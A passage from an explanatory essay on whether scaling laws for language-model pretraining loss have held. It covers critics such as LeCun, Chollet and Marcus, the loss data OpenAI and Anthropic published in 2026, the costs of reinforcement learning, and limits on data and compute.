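His numbers were also too optimistic. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by roughly a quarter. He then extended a power law without a floor by another factor of a thousand and got 1.24, well below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated as the floor for a different body of text.

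Even a perfect predictor of human text would only produce what an author would probably have written, and authors can be wrong. It therefore might not fulfil the hope, recalled in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), that a good enough model could complete the sentence "The solution to alignment is:" with a real solution to the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Low loss on human text is a reason to expect a model to have the understanding that went into the text, but a much weaker reason to expect discoveries that no author had made.

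Gwern now thinks developers should change how they scale models. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay he began in 2024, he asks why neural networks are "smart in such stupid ways". He proposes using grokking, in which a network that has long since memorised its training data suddenly learns the general rule behind it. As Goedecke explains in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, developers would train a vastly larger network for a long time on much less data. Goedecke also notes that a contest to train strong models on little text has produced no such leap in four years, which is evidence against the proposal. Gwern rates it "unlikely". If it did work, a loss curve fitted to ordinary training would not have predicted the improvement.

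Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, rejects the idea that predicting tokens is enough. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that much common sense comes from observing the world and is not written down. He also wrote that turning everything into tokens suits text but not video, and that models that do this have no good way to search for a plan that achieves a goal. In talks he has added that errors compound, so if each token has some chance of taking an answer off course, the chance of staying on course shrinks exponentially with the answer's length.

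This is the same arithmetic as p¹⁰, and it too treats the error rate as fixed and assumes that mistakes are never corrected. In practice, the error rate falls with scale, and models trained by reinforcement learning can correct mistakes in a long chain of reasoning. LeCun's point about experience of the physical world doesn't depend on this arithmetic. He still holds his position, and left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems that learn to predict abstract representations of how situations unfold instead of predicting token by token.

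François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. On this view, a high score on a familiar kind of task or a low loss on familiar kinds of text may reflect practice alone. Chollet's ARC puzzles are meant to remove the benefit of practice. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other.

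Early results supported Chollet. He reported in 2024 that scores on the first ARC test had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o after four years of scaling. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, then reached 75.7%. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, though he did not consider it general intelligence. He credited the reasoning rather than a larger pretrained model. His company, Ndea, combines neural networks with a search over possible programs.

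The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

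That rise is strong evidence against the view that current methods cannot handle unfamiliar tasks. It does not test Gwern's original argument, because the models differ from their predecessors in reinforcement learning and in how long they reason, as well as in any change to pretraining. The software around the model also affects the score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. To isolate the effect of pretraining scale, someone would have to test base models of several sizes, all trained with one recipe, on the same games with the same software.

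## Whether frontier models kept to the trend after GPT-4

To test the loss curve beyond GPT-4, outsiders would need to know the compute and loss of each later model. For more than three years the leading laboratories published almost none of these figures, so the debate was based on finished products, press reports and interviews.

### From Marcus's wall to GPT-4.5

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, argued against extrapolation in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022). He called scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever", more like Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, than like gravity. He also objected that they measure success at predicting the next word, which he did not equate with understanding. In his view, larger models had become more fluent without becoming correspondingly more truthful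 or better at reasoning. He wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

Both objections are sound, but they show only that the trend might stop, and the essay gave no way to tell when it would. A year later, GPT-4's loss matched OpenAI's forecast.

Marcus has since argued for a narrower claim, that pretraining isn't enough by itself, which is much easier to defend than the view that the whole field had hit a wall. In 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which can run code while they reason, had vindicated hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems. After GPT-5 came out that August, he wrote in *The New York Times* that the industry should stop relying on scale alone.

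Reports that scaling was yielding smaller gains reached the mainstream news in November 2024. *The Information* reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining "as we know it" would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on.

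Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also expected scaling to continue, but nobody on either side of the debate published a loss curve. The doubts soon reached policy writing. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new AI laws largely assumed more advanced AI would come from scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead.

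OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, put its pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's and found it a little better at everything. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and the model scored lower on hard mathematics than smaller models that OpenAI had trained to reason. According to Weights & Biases, a company that sells machine-learning tools, GPT-4.5's developers no longer trusted public benchmarks, which leak into training data, and relied instead on the model's loss on internal code that they had kept out of training.

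### A broken curve or an expensive one

A large run can disappoint because its loss is above the fitted curve, which would mean that the law has failed. It can also disappoint when its loss is on the curve, because the curve predicts such a small improvement for the money spent.

On the informal version of Hoffmann's curve, which has a floor of 1.69, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Going from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP lowers it by 0.39. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ lowers it by only 0.05, or 2.5%, and takes a million times as much additional compute. A laboratory on that curve could therefore forecast its loss correctly and still be unsure what it had gained for its money.

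GPT-4.5 looks more like this case. Its loss on OpenAI's internal code was 0.876, a figure the company published much later, and about 4% below GPT-4's 0.91. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's exponent gives a fall of 11%, and the curve with a floor gives 2.5%. The comparison is loose, because the text is different and OpenAI's methods must have changed. Still, 4% is not far from 2.5%, and the press reports of 2024 are compatible with loss having continued to follow the curve.

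### The loss data of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's own loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers use loss to agree on common limits. OpenAI measured 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on one fixed set of code from its codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.904 for GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, still had a similar loss. The loss then fell quickly, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI has not released.

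METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots loss against release date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

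Anthropic followed on 4 December. The author of its post was Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the values in the chart, including these:

| Claude model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
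| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, and by about 0.043 a year from then to November, counting the unreleased model. The rate roughly doubled, a much smaller change than OpenAI's break. Part of the difference is that OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in the earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

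Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, took OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). The evidence for this is now strong, since pretraining at both companies was producing better predictors at the end of 2026 than a year earlier.

Both charts have dates on the horizontal axis, and Raschka also wrote that he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP there instead. Without training FLOP, the data cannot test a scaling law. When loss falls between two dates, the developer may have moved along the curve by using more compute, or may have found a better training recipe and moved to a lower curve. So neither a kink nor a steady line in a plot against time is evidence of whether the compute law held.

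The dates are also a poor basis for forecasting. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At METR's recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to that range in two and a half to four months. At the older rate, it would need between one and a half and nearly two and a half years. Which rate applies depends on what caused the break.

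### Explanations for the faster fall

One explanation for the kink requires no new discovery. In *gw's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then did several larger training runs with computing capacity that had been growing in the meantime. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat but does not claim that it is definitely true. The hypothesis fits the timing of the kink well, and if it is right, the fast rate should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

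Some of the break could be a measurement artefact. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart understates the progress made before 2025 and makes the later fall look more abrupt. The set of held-out code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges.

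The philosopher Toby Ord raised another doubt, that newer models train on more code and so have an advantage on this test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this on 19 reasoning models with published weights. He measured their base models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses agreed closely, and his results hardly changed when he swapped one for another. OpenAI's models could still be an exception, but the use of code as the test text is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

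Better methods and data must account for part of it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, far less than many outsiders had assumed, and Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of training compute, replies in the same thread that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

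### How better recipes move the curve

If a new training recipe reaches the same loss with a quarter of the compute, the fitted curve shifts left by a factor of four, which researchers call a fourfold gain in compute efficiency. Patel and Han estimated in September 2026 that better data had improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. With Kaplan's exponent, a twelvefold gain lowers the loss by about 12% with no additional compute, slightly more than a tenfold increase in compute would.

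Such a shift would not change the slope, just as better architectures did not in Hestness and colleagues' 2017 work. But some methods help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Such a method makes the curve steeper. A team that tried it only on small models could reject it, and a forecast from those models would be too pessimistic about a large run that used it.

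A scaling law can be accurate for the training recipe it was fitted on and still poorly predict how capable a company's models will be in three years, because the company will have changed the recipe by then. Since GPT-4, forecasts that ignore such changes have tended to underestimate progress.

### Ability gains that loss does not register

Reinforcement learning also breaks the link between loss and capability, because it takes place after pretraining and so cannot change the base model's loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but considers it inadequate as the basis for a limit on AI development.

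His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The abilities below are scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 at almost the same loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar pattern, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. GPT-4.5 was weaker than o3 despite a clearly lower loss. It still scored 10 points above GPT-4o, and both models lacked the training in long reasoning that o1 and o3 had, so lower loss still brought more ability when the later training was similar. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss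 tends to set a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound.

Ivanov estimates that about half of the progress in the best open models (with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction of text. Among his 19 models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026, the ability index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. Ivanov is unsure whether the share is the same for closed models.

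The timing of the gains supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. According to the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that goes back to 2024, the industry's capability index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but this reflected OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. The loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat in 2024, when their capabilities began to improve rapidly. In 2026 their loss fell several times faster than before, but the capability indices showed no matching change in trend.

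Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR researchers offered on 5 December for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. Models also differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens to reason for longer. If progress on that skill slowed while progress in pretraining sped up, overall capability could have stayed on its earlier trend. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet separated the two effects in OpenAI's models.

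### What reasoning costs

Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training system for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to produce "log-linear" gains over thousands of steps, meaning each equal improvement in the score takes a multiple of the previous effort.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared the gains from using more compute for reinforcement learning and for inference (answering), mainly using charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. When a model used 100 times more compute for inference, its score on a mathematics test rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 33% to 66%. The second gain was about half as large, so Ord estimated that an improvement that takes 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning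 compute.

Laboratories could at first afford to scale up reinforcement learning by such factors because it was a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Multiplying a cost of 0.1% by a hundred adds only about a tenth to the total. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another factor of ten makes the whole run more than five times as expensive. Progress continued after reinforcement learning was no longer cheap, though. Ord's slopes come from a few charts, and better methods can shift these curves as they shift the loss curve.

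Users pay for longer reasoning every time they run the model, a cost that forecasts based only on training compute leave out. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared prices from 86 providers and found that the price per token for a model of a given quality fell by roughly half each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because the number of tokens reasoning models used per task grew faster than the price per token fell.

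### Whether the text and the compute will be there

Epoch AI, the research group behind the original ability index, estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text to train a 15-trillion-parameter model, using 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can train beyond that limit by repeating text or using other data. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that models can be trained on the same text about four times with little loss of benefit, and developers also use images, video and text generated by other models. But a curve fitted to fresh human text doesn't show how much these substitutes can help.

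In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI also examined electric power, chip production and delays in moving data between chips. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest constraints. That is about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, as large an increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In a 2025 follow-up, Epoch AI still expected scaling to be possible until 2030, with investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

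The step would lower the loss from 1.83 to 1.72 on the informal curve with a floor at 1.69, and from 1.43 to 0.90 on the one without a floor. Epoch AI estimated only whether someone could carry out the run.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner combined such trends to argue that general AI by 2027 was plausible. His method, "counting the OOMs", was to add up the orders of magnitude he expected from more compute and better algorithms, along with gains from making models more useful. His forecast requires that the money and electricity be available, that efficiency keep improving, and that the resulting gains produce the abilities he had in mind.

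Developers may also decide to go slower than their resources allow. Anthropic announced in late November 2026 that it would delay the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.
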